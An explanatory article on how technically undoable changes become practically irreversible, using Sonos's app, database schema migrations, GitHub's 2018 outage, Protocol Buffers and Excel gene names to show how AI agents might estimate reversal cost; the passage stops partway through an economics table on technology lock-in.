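# Practically Irreversible Changes That Are Technically Undoable: How AI Agents Can Estimate Entrenchment

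## What makes a change undoable on paper but not in practice?

Most software changes can be undone with a command that restores the old program from an archive or the old data from a backup. A change becomes practically irreversible when that command still works but so much relies on the new arrangement that nobody wants to run it. Engineers have long faced this problem, and it now also concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks such as reorganising a database with little supervision. Because an undo command usually exists, an agent that checks only for one can miss that a change is practically irreversible.

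Sonos, a maker of networked loudspeakers, ran into this problem after it replaced the phone app that controls its speakers in May 2024. The new app was full of bugs and lacked alarms, the sleep timer and key accessibility features, according to Gurman's *Sonos CEO leaving after botched app revamp led to customer revolt* (2025). The obvious remedy was to re-release the old app, S2. On 19 August, Android Authority's *The new Sonos app is such a disaster* (2024) relayed a report that senior people at the company were discussing this. The chief executive, Patrick Spence, ruled it out a day later in a question session on Reddit, according to MobileSyrup.

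A customer copied Spence's explanation into a thread on Sonos's own forum, *Is Sonos going to rewind the last release given the problems?* (2024). The app works with software on the speakers and on Sonos's servers, and the company had been updating both since the launch. After testing the old app against the updated system, Sonos concluded that "re-releasing S2 would make the problems worse, not better". Gurman later wrote that Sonos had found the move impossible for engineering reasons. Spence's own wording is weaker and fits the subject better, because it implies that Sonos could have restored the old app but expected this to leave customers worse off.

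Some customers did not believe this. One reported in the thread that the old app ran fine on speakers that still had the old firmware, the software built into a device. This fits Spence's account, because the later updates never reached those speakers. Another customer argued that Sonos could bring back the last old version without touching the speakers, mainly by relaxing a version check, and would lose only support for the Ace, its new headphones. That does contradict Spence, who gave no test results in his statement and had good reason to want the subject closed. Customers may also remember the old app as better than it was, since TechRadar's *Sorry, Sonos fans* notes that people used to complain about S2 as well. Even if the second customer was right, bringing back the old version would have removed support for the headphones from people who had just bought them.

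Keeping the new app was expensive as well. Sonos' *SONO Q4 2024 Earnings Call* put planned spending on the recovery at $20 million to $30 million. The company held back two major products, Spence left in January 2025, and Sonos released nothing new that year, according to Engadget's *'Sonos 27' brings a refreshed UI to the app*. Revenue fell 16% in the quarter that ended in September 2024, though Sonos also blamed weak spending on its kind of product. More than two years after the launch, *Sonos is finally rolling out an update for its insanely bad app* (Gangwar, 2026) was still reporting repairs to the redesign. Spence also maintained that the redesign itself had been right, so the recovery spending can't quite be read as a lower bound on what Sonos thought going back would cost.

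### Two senses of "reversible"

Describing the Sonos case requires two terms. A change is *technically reversible* if some available sequence of operations would restore the system it altered to its earlier state. It is *practically reversible* if people can restore the earlier arrangement without placing an unacceptable burden on anyone affected or destroying legitimate later work, meaning data, edits or programs that people created in good faith after the change.

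The app change remained technically reversible throughout, since the old version still existed and a few customers were running it on old phones. If Spence was right about the tests, the change was no longer practically reversible by August. Sonos might have been able to take the speakers and the cloud back to May along with the app, but that would have thrown away three months of other updates, and the second definition rules out destroying later work.

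### A customer database

In a smaller, invented case, a company keeps its customer records in a database table with a row for each customer and a column for each kind of fact. The *schema* describes this structure, and a *schema migration* changes the structure and converts the existing data where needed. An AI agent told to tidy the database merges two columns, given_name and family_name, into one, full_name. The company has one million customers and gains 5,000 a day. The agent saves a copy of the two old columns and prepares a second migration that reverses the first and takes an hour to run.

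The saved copy matters because the agent could not reliably recover the old columns by splitting the full names. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, gives the example of the Icelandic name Björk Guðmundsdóttir. The second word shows whose daughter she is and is not a family name in the Western sense. A rule that files the last word under family_name would run without an error, but the resulting letters would address her as "Ms. Guðmundsdóttir", a form Icelanders do not use.

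The merged name also appears in two places outside the database. One is an export file, a copy of the customer list that other departments and firms load into their own programs. The file has a *data format*, an agreed layout for storing or exchanging data. If the layout changes from two name fields to one, every program that reads the file has to change too. According to *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, changes to agreements of this kind are the most common reason its engineers cannot roll software back.

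The same guide gives an example of two changes that can each be undone alone but not together, a problem that someone checking changes one at a time could miss. Engineers first release a version of a program that can read a new format, then a version that writes it. They can safely undo either release by itself. Once the second version has written some files, though, they cannot go back past both releases, because the original program cannot read those files.

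The other place is an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that outside programs can send and the answers they get back. For example, a delivery firm's program might send a request for customer 4711 and receive the name and address. The *API contract* is what the interface's owner promises to the programs that call it, such as that each answer will contain a field named given_name. *Backwards compatibility*, part of Google's API design rules, calls APIs "fundamentally contracts with users" because users write programs expecting the interface to keep working. *Dependents* are the programs, organisations and people that rely on the thing that changed, including the delivery firm, its program, and the clerk in accounts whose spreadsheet sorts the export file by family name.

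### The cost of going back

The *reversal cost*, R(t), is everything it would take to go back at time t after the change, including the burden on other people. On the evening of the merge it is small: an hour of computing, someone to watch it, and perhaps an apology to the delivery firm. A month later the command still takes an hour, but 150,000 customers have joined, and the company has only ever recorded their full names. The delivery firm has also rewritten its program to read full_name, and the clerk has rebuilt the spreadsheet. Going back would break the program and the spreadsheet again.

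*Entrenchment* is the growth of the reversal cost after a change, as data, users and dependents build up around it. Measured from the moment of the change, it is

R(t) − R(0).

The undo command's running time contributes almost nothing to this difference, so it is a poor guide to the difference. R(t) also doesn't have to rise at every moment. For example, it drops a little if the delivery firm goes out of business.

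The idea of putting a number on reversibility has a precedent outside software. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, were concerned with social movements, and with choices such as growing large or taking a political side that are easier to make than to take back. (Option value is the expected value of still having a choice available later.) They define the reversibility of a decision to leave state A for state B as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A:

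reversibility = 1 / (direct cost of going from B back to A).

Their simplest example is a white cloth, which its owner can dye black at any time but can make white again only with much more work. The definition makes reversibility a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. When return is impossible, the direct cost is infinite and reversibility is zero.

For the customer database, the definition leaves out two things. The first is much of the cost to other people. In a footnote, Schubert and Garfinkel explain "direct cost" with the example of returning a developed Sequoia National Park to wilderness. The cost includes demolishing the buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost from any businesses that have to leave. They weigh the value of being in each state separately, and that revenue is part of the value of development, so including it in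 the cost of return would count it twice. They don't exclude all such losses, since they list the members driven away by the process among the direct costs of growing a movement. But the businesses in the park are like the delivery firm in the database example, and an agent that counted only the technical work of going back would still estimate one hour. R(t) therefore includes the disruption that going back causes such parties. It excludes whatever makes the new arrangement better in general, which belongs in the comparison of the two states, as it does for Schubert and Garfinkel.

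The formula also leaves out time. This hardly matters for a dyed cloth, which costs about the same to bleach next month as today. But if a database takin 5,000 customers a day, a single figure for the cost of return is out of date by the next morning. Replacing the constant with 1/R(t) would account for this, but R(t) is hard to estimate because, at the moment of decision, every value after the first is a forecast.

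### Rollback, compensation and repair

A *rollback* returns a system to a recorded earlier state or version. It suits a system that nobody else has changed in the meantime. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for programmers of cloud services, warns that restoring the original state can overwrite changes made by other running copies of the program. In such cases, Microsoft recommends *compensation*, a further action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. For example, cancelling a flight removes the booking but may refund only part of the fare. Compensation can also fail, and sometimes a person has to finish it by hand.

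The third course is to repair forward, which means keeping the change and fixing what is wrong with it. Microsoft's example is a customer who has booked three flights and then cannot get a room at the chosen hotel. It is better for the booking system to offer a different hotel and let the customer decide whether to cancel anything than to cancel the flights itself. Sonos rejected the rollback and used the other two courses. It compensated professional installers whose work the app had held up, through what it called a make-good program, but spent most of its effort on repairing forward, with an update every two weeks. In the database example, repairing forward could mean keeping full_name and adding a field for the name customers want to see on letters.

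Engineers sometimes know in advance when they will no longer be able to go back. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, which deals with processes that run across several services, calls the point of no return the "pivot transaction". After the pivot succeeds, the process must finish to reach a consistent state. The designer can see the pivot on a diagram and put the important checks before it. Entrenchment has no such marker. At some point between May and August, an ordinary update to a speaker or a server, or more likely a run of them, made it impractical for Sonos to return to the old app, and nobody seems to have noticed at the time. Spence had been hopeful about the old app "until very recently". Sonos owned every part of the system and still had to run extensive tests to learn how hard it would be to go back.

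### Data, users and dependents

R(t) rises for three reasons. New data arrives in the new form and does not fit the old one. Users learn the new arrangement, build habits on it and make purchases because of it, as the buyers of the Ace headphones did. Dependents adapt to the change, so reverting it would be a breaking change for each of them. The mix varies by case. At Sonos, if Spence's account is right, most of the increase came from dependents, namely speaker and cloud software, and very little from new data. In the customer database, new data accumulates from the first day at a rate the agent can look up, but the agent cannot learn from the database how many people have loaded the export file into something of their own.

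If the agent had instead merged the columns, deleted the originals and saved no copy, the company could have recovered the data only by asking all one million customers for it. The work involved would depend very little on what happened afterwards. A check at the moment of action can catch this mistake because the loss is immediate and visible in the command. The merge with a saved copy rightly passes the same check, since an hour's work would undo it that evening. To catch the mistake in that case, the agent would need to estimate R(t) for the day when somebody is likely to want the old columns back. At Sonos, about three months passed between the release of the new app and the decision on whether to return to the old one.

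## Why does new data make a database change hard to take back?

Many database tools let programmers pair each schema migration with a second script that reverses it, called a *down migration* or undo migration. In an example from *Undo migrations*, a page in Redgate's manual for the tool Flyway, the forward script creates an empty table for cars, adds a column for driving-licence numbers to the table of owners, and inserts one brand, DeLorean. The undo script deletes DeLorean and drops the column and the new table. Running it a minute later restores the database, but running it a month later also deletes every car and licence number that people have entered since, without raising an error.

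An undo script contains instructions about tables and columns but not the data they held, so it can rebuild the structure but not the contents. Redgate warns that such scripts work for schema changes "but not so well for undoing data changes". Redgate's *Automating Flyway Undos* distinguishes data that the forward migration deleted, which no structural script can restore, from data that arrived while the new version was live, which somebody has to find a place for. New data rarely matters on a developer's own machine because little or none arrives between the change and its reversal, so an undo script can pass every test there and still do damage in production.

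Some migration tools try to catch this. Prisma has no down migrations. Its *Rollbacks and recovery* explains that users undo a change by planning another migration back to the earlier structure. The planner prompts for consent before it writes a step that drops a column, and Prisma advises users to copy any data they need first. By default, Atlas checks that a table or column is empty before a rollback drops it, and aborts if it isn't.

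Neither precaution would help much with the customer database. Rolling back the change means dropping the full_name column, which holds a million values from the first minute. Atlas's check would block the rollback both on the first evening, when the company could rebuild every value from the saved copy, and a month later, when 150,000 of the names exist nowhere else.

### A month of undivided names

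The down migration can recreate given_name and family_name and fill in the original million rows from the saved copy. But for the 150,000 customers who joined during the month, it has to leave those columns blank or split the names by a rule.

Suppose a rule can settle 95% of the 150,000 names. A person must decide the other 7,500, which at two minutes each takes 250 hours, or a little over six weeks. Each day's delay in deciding whether to undo the change adds another 250 ambiguous names, which take eight hours and twenty minutes to settle, slightly more than a clerk's working day. The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on where the customers come from. At 1% the clerk would have 1,500 names to settle, and at 20% there would be 30,000. Two minutes is also optimistic, because often only the customer knows the answer.

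The other 95% may contain mistakes too. A program can easily flag a name with four words, but "Björk Guðmundsdóttir" has only two, so nobody would review that row.

Even among the original million customers, some will have changed their names after marrying or corrected a misspelling during the month, and the saved copy still has their old names. A script that copied everything back would undo those changes. To avoid this, it could join each saved pair of names and restore the pair only if the result matches the current full_name. The rest would go to the clerk.

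### What has to survive for the change to be invertible

The question of what the company must keep has an exact answer, which goes back to *Update Semantics of Relational Views* (1981). In it, Bancilhon and Spyratos studied how to carry edits from a derived form of data, called a *view*, back to the original. They treat a view as a function f that turns each state s of the database into a state f(s) of the view. The merge is such a function, since it computes full_name from the two old columns.

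It also loses information, because different originals can give the same result. "Anna Maria" with the family name "Rossi" and "Anna" with the family name "Maria Rossi" both become "Anna Maria Rossi". A *complement* of f is a second function g that distinguishes such cases:

if s ≠ s′ and f(s) = f(s′), then g(s) ≠ g(s′).

Put differently, f(s) and g(s) together are enough to work out s. The merge is invertible for exactly those records whose complement still exists.

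The agent's copy of the two columns is a complement, but a bulky one. If the merge joins the names with a space, the agent only needs to store the number of words in each customer's given name. Storage is cheap, but *Synthesizing Symmetric Lenses* (2018) points out that complements "must be stored and managed somehow". Someone at the company has to keep each number matched to the right customer, and the next agent told to tidy the database has to leave the numbers alone.

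Bancilhon and Spyratos proved that, unless a view keeps everything or nothing, it has more than one minimal complement. They also showed that the choice of complement affects later edits, because their method applies an edit to the original data while holding the complement fixed. On the day of the merge, for instance, the number of words in the family name would work as well as the number in the given name. But suppose Anna Maria Rossi, whose given name is Anna Maria, shortens her name to Anna Rossi. If the program keeps the given name at two words, it files "Anna Rossi" as the given name and leaves the family name empty. Keeping the family name at one word gives the right answer. If she instead becomes Anna Maria Rossi Bianchi, with Rossi Bianchi as her family name, the given-name count gives the right answer and the family-name count makes Rossi part of the given name. So a complement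 that worked perfectly on the day of the merge can still give wrong answers for records edited since.

Bancilhon and Spyratos assumed that users must be able to cancel any update they are allowed to make. Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, objected that without this requirement, there are other reasonable ways to translate edits to a view into changes to the underlying database. That seems right, but it means a designer has to require reversibility rather than assume that a sensible translation will provide it.

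Programming-language researchers later developed the idea into *lenses*, pairs of functions that translate data in both directions. In the version by Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, the function get computes the new form a from the old form c, and putback combines an edited new form with the old data. A well-behaved lens obeys two laws:

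putback(get(c), c) = c

get(putback(a, c)) = a

The first law requires that data stay the same when it is translated to the new form and back without an edit. The second requires that any edit made in the new form be preserved when the data is translated to the old form and back.

Their example is an address book with a phone number and a web page for each person. A user edits a simpler version that has only the phone numbers, changing Pat's number, removing Chris and adding Jo. When the lens applies these edits to the full address book, Pat keeps the old web page, but the address book never had one for Jo, so the lens fills in a default, the address of Google's home page.

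That default is wrong for Jo, yet it breaks neither law. Similarly, a rule that files Guðmundsdóttir as a family name is wrong but satisfies the second law, because joining the two parts restores the correct full name. An agent could run this round-trip test on all 150,000 new rows, see no failures, and still misname thousands of people.

Wagner (2014), in *Symmetric Edit Lenses*, makes the complement an explicit part of the lens:

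get: X → Y × C

put: Y × C → X

Here X is the old form, Y is the new form and C is the set of possible complements. C includes the value *missing* for records that have never had a complement. In Wagner's example, one list gives composers' dates and another gives their countries. When someone adds Monteverdi to the list with dates, the other list shows "?country?" until a person types in "Italy".

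In these terms, the customer database has a million rows with a complement and a growing number marked *missing*. If nobody leaves, the share of rows that the company can restore exactly after t days is at most

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 5,000t).

That is 87% after 30 days and 50% after 200. Edits to the original names push it lower.

Undoing a change can also lose data even when making the change lost none. The research group Ink & Switch built an issue tracker in which each task had a tick box for "complete". Its paper *Project Cambria* describes how the developers later replaced the box with three statuses: to do, in progress and done. Every ticked or unticked box has an obvious status, so this change lost nothing. But once people have marked tasks as in progress, the old format can only show those tasks as unticked, the same as tasks nobody has started. The developers had the same problem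 when they let several people share a task, because the old format shows only the first person. An agent that checked only whether making each change would lose data would have approved both.

### Keeping both forms alive

Reversing a schema change would matter less if the old and new schemas could both stay in use. *Living in Parallel Realities* (Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) presents InVerDa, a system that makes this possible. A developer describes the change in a small language, BiDEL, and InVerDa generates the code that lets programs read and write the same data through either version. Extra tables serve as a complement, storing whatever data one version would otherwise lose.

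Herrmann and colleagues proved that data written through one version and stored in the form of the other comes back unchanged. In their examples, the BiDEL scripts were up to 359 times shorter than equivalent handwritten code. This helps because keeping several versions consistent by hand is difficult and error-prone, according to *Evolution Language Framework for Persistent Objects* (2025).

InVerDa still can't supply information that nobody collected. To drop a column, the developer has to provide a function that computes its value for rows added under the new version. Sometimes the right value is obvious, as in Herrmann and colleagues' example of a task manager whose phone app lists only tasks of priority 1. Any task that a user enters in the app must have priority 1. No function can determine family names with that certainty. The developer could supply the same splitting rule as before,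 but the family names InVerDa preserved would still be guesses.

### Three ways back

After a month, the company can restore a snapshot, run an inverse migration or repair forward. Each has a different cost.

Restoring a snapshot from the evening of the merge recovers the name columns exactly, but it also removes 150,000 customers, their orders, and every other change made to the database that month. The company could export those records before restoring the snapshot and reload them afterwards, but it would have to convert them to the old form, which would again require the 7,500 decisions. In the first hour after the merge, though, only about 200 customers have joined, so restoring the snapshot and retyping their details might be the least work.

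An inverse migration keeps the new customers and uses a rule to split their names. Once the script has run, nobody can tell a family name that a customer supplied from one that the rule guessed, unless someone added a column to record the difference. This also makes later corrections harder, because the staff don't know which rows to doubt.

Repairing forward could mean keeping full_name and putting the two old columns back beside it. These would be blank for the new customers, who would fill them in the next time they log in. This destroys nothing, but it doesn't restore the earlier arrangement, because programs that need a family name will have to handle blanks for months, perhaps permanently for customers who never return. A staged migration, which keeps both the old and new columns in use for a while, would have avoided much of this.

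GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had to make a similar choice in October 2018, with much less time. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis*, routine maintenance cut the connection between its US East Coast network hub and its main data centre there for 43 seconds. By the time the connection returned, the software that manages GitHub's databases had made West Coast servers the primary ones, which accept new data, and GitHub's applications began writing to them.

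The East Coast servers, however, had accepted a few seconds' worth of writes that never reached the West Coast. Each side now held data that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely switch back. The West Coast was missing few writes (954 for one of the busiest groups of databases), but the East Coast was missing more and more. By the time the engineers weighed their options, the West Coast had been taking in users' work for nearly 40 minutes.

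They decided to keep it and "fail forward", which meant rebuilding the East Coast databases from backups and letting them catch up. Meanwhile, applications in the East would have to send their writes across the country, which would make much of the site too slow to use. Loading terabytes of backups took hours. GitHub also paused the messages it sends to other programs and the building of users' websites, and over five million messages and 80,000 builds queued up. About 200,000 of the messages expired and the system dropped them. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, though its staff were still reconciling the stranded writes a week later.

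The engineers also misjudged how long the repair would take. At about 06:51 UTC they assumed it would continue at the same pace and told users to expect recovery in two hours. The databases were in sync about nine and a half hours after that estimate. Catching up slowed because people in Europe and then America started work and wrote more data. GitHub had tested its backup procedure daily and knew how long that part took, so the error came mainly from the load that users added during the repair.

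Nobody had changed a schema, and outside programs had hardly had time to adapt, so the outage is a fairly clear example of how new data alone can make a change harder to reverse. This can happen quickly, since a few seconds of writes on one side were enough to rule out a simple return.

### Experiments on recovery after later work

Outages have no control group, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested the effect of later work directly in *Can You Undo It?*, which also proposes five classes of reversibility for AI agents' actions. They set up small files and databases, made the kind of change an agent might make, sometimes added a later change by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's change.

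For files, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's edit. The first restores a saved copy of the whole file. The second does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a *three-way merge*, uses the saved copy to separate the agent's changes from anyone else's, then removes only the agent's. They tried each method in four situations on four versions of a file that differed in character set and line endings, for 48 observations in all. Within each cell below, all four versions gave the same result.

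| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Defers and keeps the later edit | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Defers and keeps the later edit | Defers and keeps the later edit |

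"Defers" means the program leaves the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In the remaining situation, the program could not save a copy first, so it blocked the agent's edit and there was nothing to undo.

Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one. The merge did better when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, neither the merge nor the simple check could complete the undo.

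Waghmare and Sufi's second experiment covered Git, a program that records successive versions of files, and SQLite, a small database program. It used six tools that agents can call, in 16 scenarios with two texts each, and a complete repeat of the 32 observations gave identical results. In one scenario, the tool created a table, someone inserted a row into it, and the undo step dropped the table, deleting the row both times. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have reported a perfect recovery. When the experimenters added a guard that first looked for later rows, it blocked the drop and the row survived.

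The Git tests exposed a different mistake. The usual way to undo the latest commit (a recorded set of changes) is to move the project's history back by one step. When another contributor had committed after the agent, this removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. It happened in both tests, although the contributor's file was still on the disk. An agent that records "move back one step" as its undo plan therefore has the wrong plan once someone else commits.

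One approach worked well in SQLite. The experimenters saved a row's earlier value, and their undo step restored it only if no one had altered that row since. A change to another row didn't prevent the undo, but if the same row had changed, the undo step left the newer value in place. Comparing saved and current names in the customer database would protect later work in much the same way.

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test has to check both that the mistaken effect is gone and that later legitimate work is still there. The customer database shows why the second check is necessary. An agent that judged its rollback by comparing the database with its state on the evening of the merge would give a perfect score to restoring the snapshot, which deletes 150,000 customers, and a lower score to any method that kept them.

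The counts are weak evidence of how often rollbacks destroy work. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe particular weaknesses, and overwriting a file with an older copy will always erase what is newer. The four file versions differ in ways that hardly affect this outcome, so "eight out of eight" is closer to two demonstrations than to eight independent trials. The later edit was also always complete before the undo began, whereas at GitHub new data kept arriving during the repair and was a large part of the difficulty.

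The test files and tables were also tiny, and the experimenters knew which change was the later work because they had added it themselves. In a live database, somebody has to distinguish legitimate additions from the consequences of the mistake. Every row in the SQLite tests also fitted the structure of the database it went back into. None resembled the 7,500 ambiguous names, which a careful program could preserve without being able to determine how to write them in the old columns.

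## Why do data formats outlast the decision to drop them?

A company that restores its own database still cannot recall the export files it has already sent out. Suppose the company in the running example writes one customer file every night. On the day of the merge, it and its partners hold years of files with the columns given_name and family_name. A month later they also hold 30 files with full_name. If the company then reverts the program that writes the file, new files will have two name columns again, but those 30 files will still have full_name.

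The revert can't remove the second format, which has been in circulation since the first night after the merge. It makes the series harder to read, because a program that chooses the layout by date now needs two changeover dates instead of one. Anyone who loads a file written after the revert also gets the guessed family names.

The programs that read the file also don't all change at once. *Proto Best Practices*, a guide to Google's Protocol Buffers message format, warns that the programs at the two ends of a connection never update at exactly the same time, and that either may be rolled back. It also tells developers to assume that some log still holds data in any format that was ever live.

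A format change is *backward compatible* if programs built for the new format can read old data, which keeps the archive readable. It is *forward compatible* if programs built for the old format can read new data, which protects anyone who has not upgraded yet. The merge has neither property, because new files lack the family_name field that old programs read, and old files lack the full_name field that new programs read. Reverting the program that writes the files therefore breaks the programs of everyone who adapted promptly, while a department that ignored the change all month can use its old program again.

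If the agent had added full_name and kept the old columns, any program that finds columns by name would still have worked. Protobuf's *Language Guide (editions)* classes such additions as safe because old programs ignore fields they don't recognise. Developers can delete a field, but they must never reuse the number that identifies it. If they do, a program that reads old data as the new field may report an error, which the guide calls the best case, or it may corrupt data or leak personal information.

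Some changes are safe only with careful timing. For example, developers can widen the range of a number field if no program writes a number outside the old range until every program that reads the field has the new definition. The guide advises against this when people outside the organisation use the format, because the format's owner can't tell when they have all upgraded.

### Required fields in Protocol Buffers

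Protocol Buffers once let developers mark a field as *required*, which made programs reject any message that lacked it. Adding a required field makes new programs reject old messages, and removing one makes old programs reject new messages.

Kenton Varda's *FAQ* for Cap'n Proto, a competing format, describes how removing a required field can go wrong. Two servers, Alice and Bob, exchange messages through a relay that needs only the address on each message. Alice's developers make an obsolete field optional, update both servers, test them together, and release a version of Alice that omits it. The relay doesn't use the field, but it still runs an older build that checks the whole message before reading any of it. It therefore rejects the message along with everything else in the same batch, and services unrelated to Alice and Bob start to fail.

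The story is invented, but Varda says that things like it happened at Google "many times". Posting as kentonv in an online discussion, Varda said the outages occurred in Google's search infrastructure between about 2005 and 2010, when dozens of teams sent data through one relay. Varda promotes a rival format, but Google's own guide also says that required fields were a bad idea. An agent that searched for programs using the obsolete field would have found Alice and Bob but missed the relay.

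Developers can safely remove a required field only in stages. Every program that writes the field has to keep filling it until developers have marked it optional in every copy of the format definition and updated every program that reads it. Varda recalls teams filling unused fields with dummy data because the definition still required them.

The third version of Protocol Buffers, released in 2016, dropped required fields. Nine years later, Young de la Sota (2025), in *Tip of the week #8*, reported that Google's internal compiler rejected new required fields but still had a very large list of existing ones that it allowed. The latest version of the language has a LEGACY_REQUIRED setting for required fields that developers bring over from the old version. Young de la Sota, writing for a company that sells Protocol Buffers tools, considers a required field impossible to remove once it has spread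 beyond one team. That may be too strong for fields with few users, but it seems about right for widely used ones, given Google's list.

### A tab and a dozen users

*Make* is a program that builds software by following instructions in a file called a Makefile. Each command in the file has to start with a tab. Spaces look the same on the screen but don't work, and programmers have been using them by mistake since the 1970s.

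According to a popular story, make's author, Stuart Feldman, refused to remove the tab requirement because dozens of people already relied on it. Stillwell (2015), in *Tabs and Makefile*, asked Feldman by email whether this was true, and Feldman replied that it was "only partly true". Feldman had used the tab as a shortcut after having trouble with a new tool for recognising patterns in text. Within a few weeks a dozen friends were using make. Feldman knew the tab was a bad idea but did not want to disrupt them, and instead, in Feldman's words, "wrought havoc on tens of millions".

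Feldman recalled this almost forty years later. His earlier account, reprinted in *The Art of Unix Programming*, also mentions about a dozen users but does not say that he already disliked the tab. His regret may partly be hindsight.

If each of Feldman's dozen users had five Makefiles, changing the tab syntax would have meant editing 60 files, perhaps an afternoon's work. Feldman compared that work with the benefit to those same users, and by that comparison leaving the tab alone was reasonable. But almost everyone the decision would inconvenience had not started using make yet. GNU make now lets a Makefile's author choose another character, but the tab remains the default because changing it would break existing files.

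### Genes that turned into dates

Microsoft Excel converts entries that look like dates into dates. For example, it changed SEPT1, the symbol geneticists used for the gene septin 1, to 1 September without warning. Researchers first described the problem in 2004. Twelve years later, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, found such errors in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files (19.6%).

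That publicity doesn't seem to have reduced the errors. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9%. The higher figure doesn't show that the problem grew, because the second scan covered different journals and detected a kind of error that the first had missed. But the yearly share in the second scan stayed between 28% and 33%, with no decline after 2016.

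The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names of human genes, first tried to teach people to change their Excel settings. But it could not reach everyone who lists genes in Excel, as its *Summer newsletter 2020* explained, so it renamed the genes during 2019 after several rounds of consultation that drew mixed reactions from researchers. For example, SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. *The importance of being the HGNC* reports a total of 27 renamed genes.

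The committee made this change even though its rules, which Bruford, Braschi and colleagues set out in *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*, prioritize stable symbols. It even keeps some placeholder names because they have become "entrenched in the literature". Here two entrenched conventions conflicted, and it was easier to change 27 symbols than the habits of everyone who uses Excel.

Renaming the genes did not change files that researchers had already published, so the same gene can now appear as SEPT1, SEPTIN1 or a date. Most dates correspond to a single gene, but MARC1 and MARCH1 both become 1 March, which loses information just as the merged name column does. In *Gene Updater*, Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022) examined 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene symbols and found dates in 28. Their repair tool could restore 22 of these. The other six contained an ambiguous date and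 had no column describing the genes to serve as the complement. The sample is small, and 18 of the 28 files came from one journal.

A complement can also be a convention. In *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use*, a 2026 survey of patients in Türkiye, a spreadsheet turned 11 answers into dates. One patient's answers 1, 3 and 4, typed as "1.3.4", became 1 March 2004. The researchers could recover the original answers because they always listed them in ascending order, and all 11 matched the paper questionnaires.

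In 2023, Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* announced Microsoft's response, a setting that stops Excel from converting text to dates. Users have to find it and turn the conversion off, and the setting has no effect while a macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) is running. Microsoft presumably left the conversion on by default because far more Excel users type dates than gene names.

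Renaming can also make old data harder to use. According to *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (2026), 3,253 of the 22,588 gene names on a laboratory chip from 2016 changed in the following eight years, so current analysis software may not recognise the old names. The paper recommends permanent identifiers such as HGNC:2879, which are less likely to change than names. Similarly, Protocol Buffers identifies fields by number in stored binary messages, so developers can rename a field without affecting those messages.

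### Values that merely happened to stay the same

A format can also become hard to change in places where its designers left room for change. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a browser opens a connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and the server should ignore any it doesn't recognise. If the lists rarely change, a server that wrongly rejects unknown entries can work for years without its makers noticing the bug. When a browser adds a new method to its list, its connections to that server fail.

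Engineers call this *protocol ossification*. It is an instance of Hyrum's law, the observation that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system. Much of it comes from middleboxes, devices such as firewalls that inspect traffic between two computers. Neither computer controls them, and their owners may not update them for years.

The designers of TLS 1.3, which came out in 2018, found that too many servers and middleboxes failed when they received an unfamiliar version number. The designers therefore left the original version field at the value for TLS 1.2 and put the real version in a separate extension. Every connection still includes the old field, although it no longer indicates which version the browser prefers.

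RFC 8701 (Benjamin, 2020) describes GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), a way to prevent this. It reserves a set of values that will never mean anything. A browser picks some at random and includes them in the lists it sends. A correct server ignores them, while a faulty one fails at once, so its makers can fix it easily while they are still testing it.

RFC 9170, *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), generalises the idea, arguing that the best way to keep an extension point working is to use it regularly for real purposes. It treats dummy values as a substitute where real use is rare. However, a lazy programmer could write code that ignores the reserved dummy values and still rejects every other unfamiliar value. Dummy values also test only whether equipment tolerates something new, not whether a real extension would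 work.

The company could do something similar with its export file by occasionally reordering the columns or adding an empty one. Programs that assume the family name is in the third column would fail in the first week instead of the fifth year. This would make it easier to add full_name later, but not to remove family_name, because a program that sorts by family name needs that column wherever it is.

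### The economics of an installed base

Economists studied this kind of problem before most of these formats existed. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who take turns choosing between two technologies. Each person has a preference, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which Arthur calls *increasing returns* to adoption.

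Suppose that firms choosing a layout for customer lists arrive in random order, and that half prefer split names and half prefer full names. A firm gets a benefit of 10 from the layout it prefers and 5 from the other, plus 2 for every earlier firm that chose the same layout, because it can exchange files with those firms.

| Arrival | Prefers | Value of split names | Value of full names | Chooses | Split–full total |
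|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split | 10 | 5 | Split | 1–0 |
| 2 | Full | 7 | 10 | Full | 1–1 |
| 3 | Split | 12 | 7 | Split | 2–1 |
| 4 | Split | 14 | 7 | Split | 3–1 |
| 5 | Split | 16 | 7 | Split | 4–1 |
| 6 | Full | 13 | 12 | Split | 5–1 |

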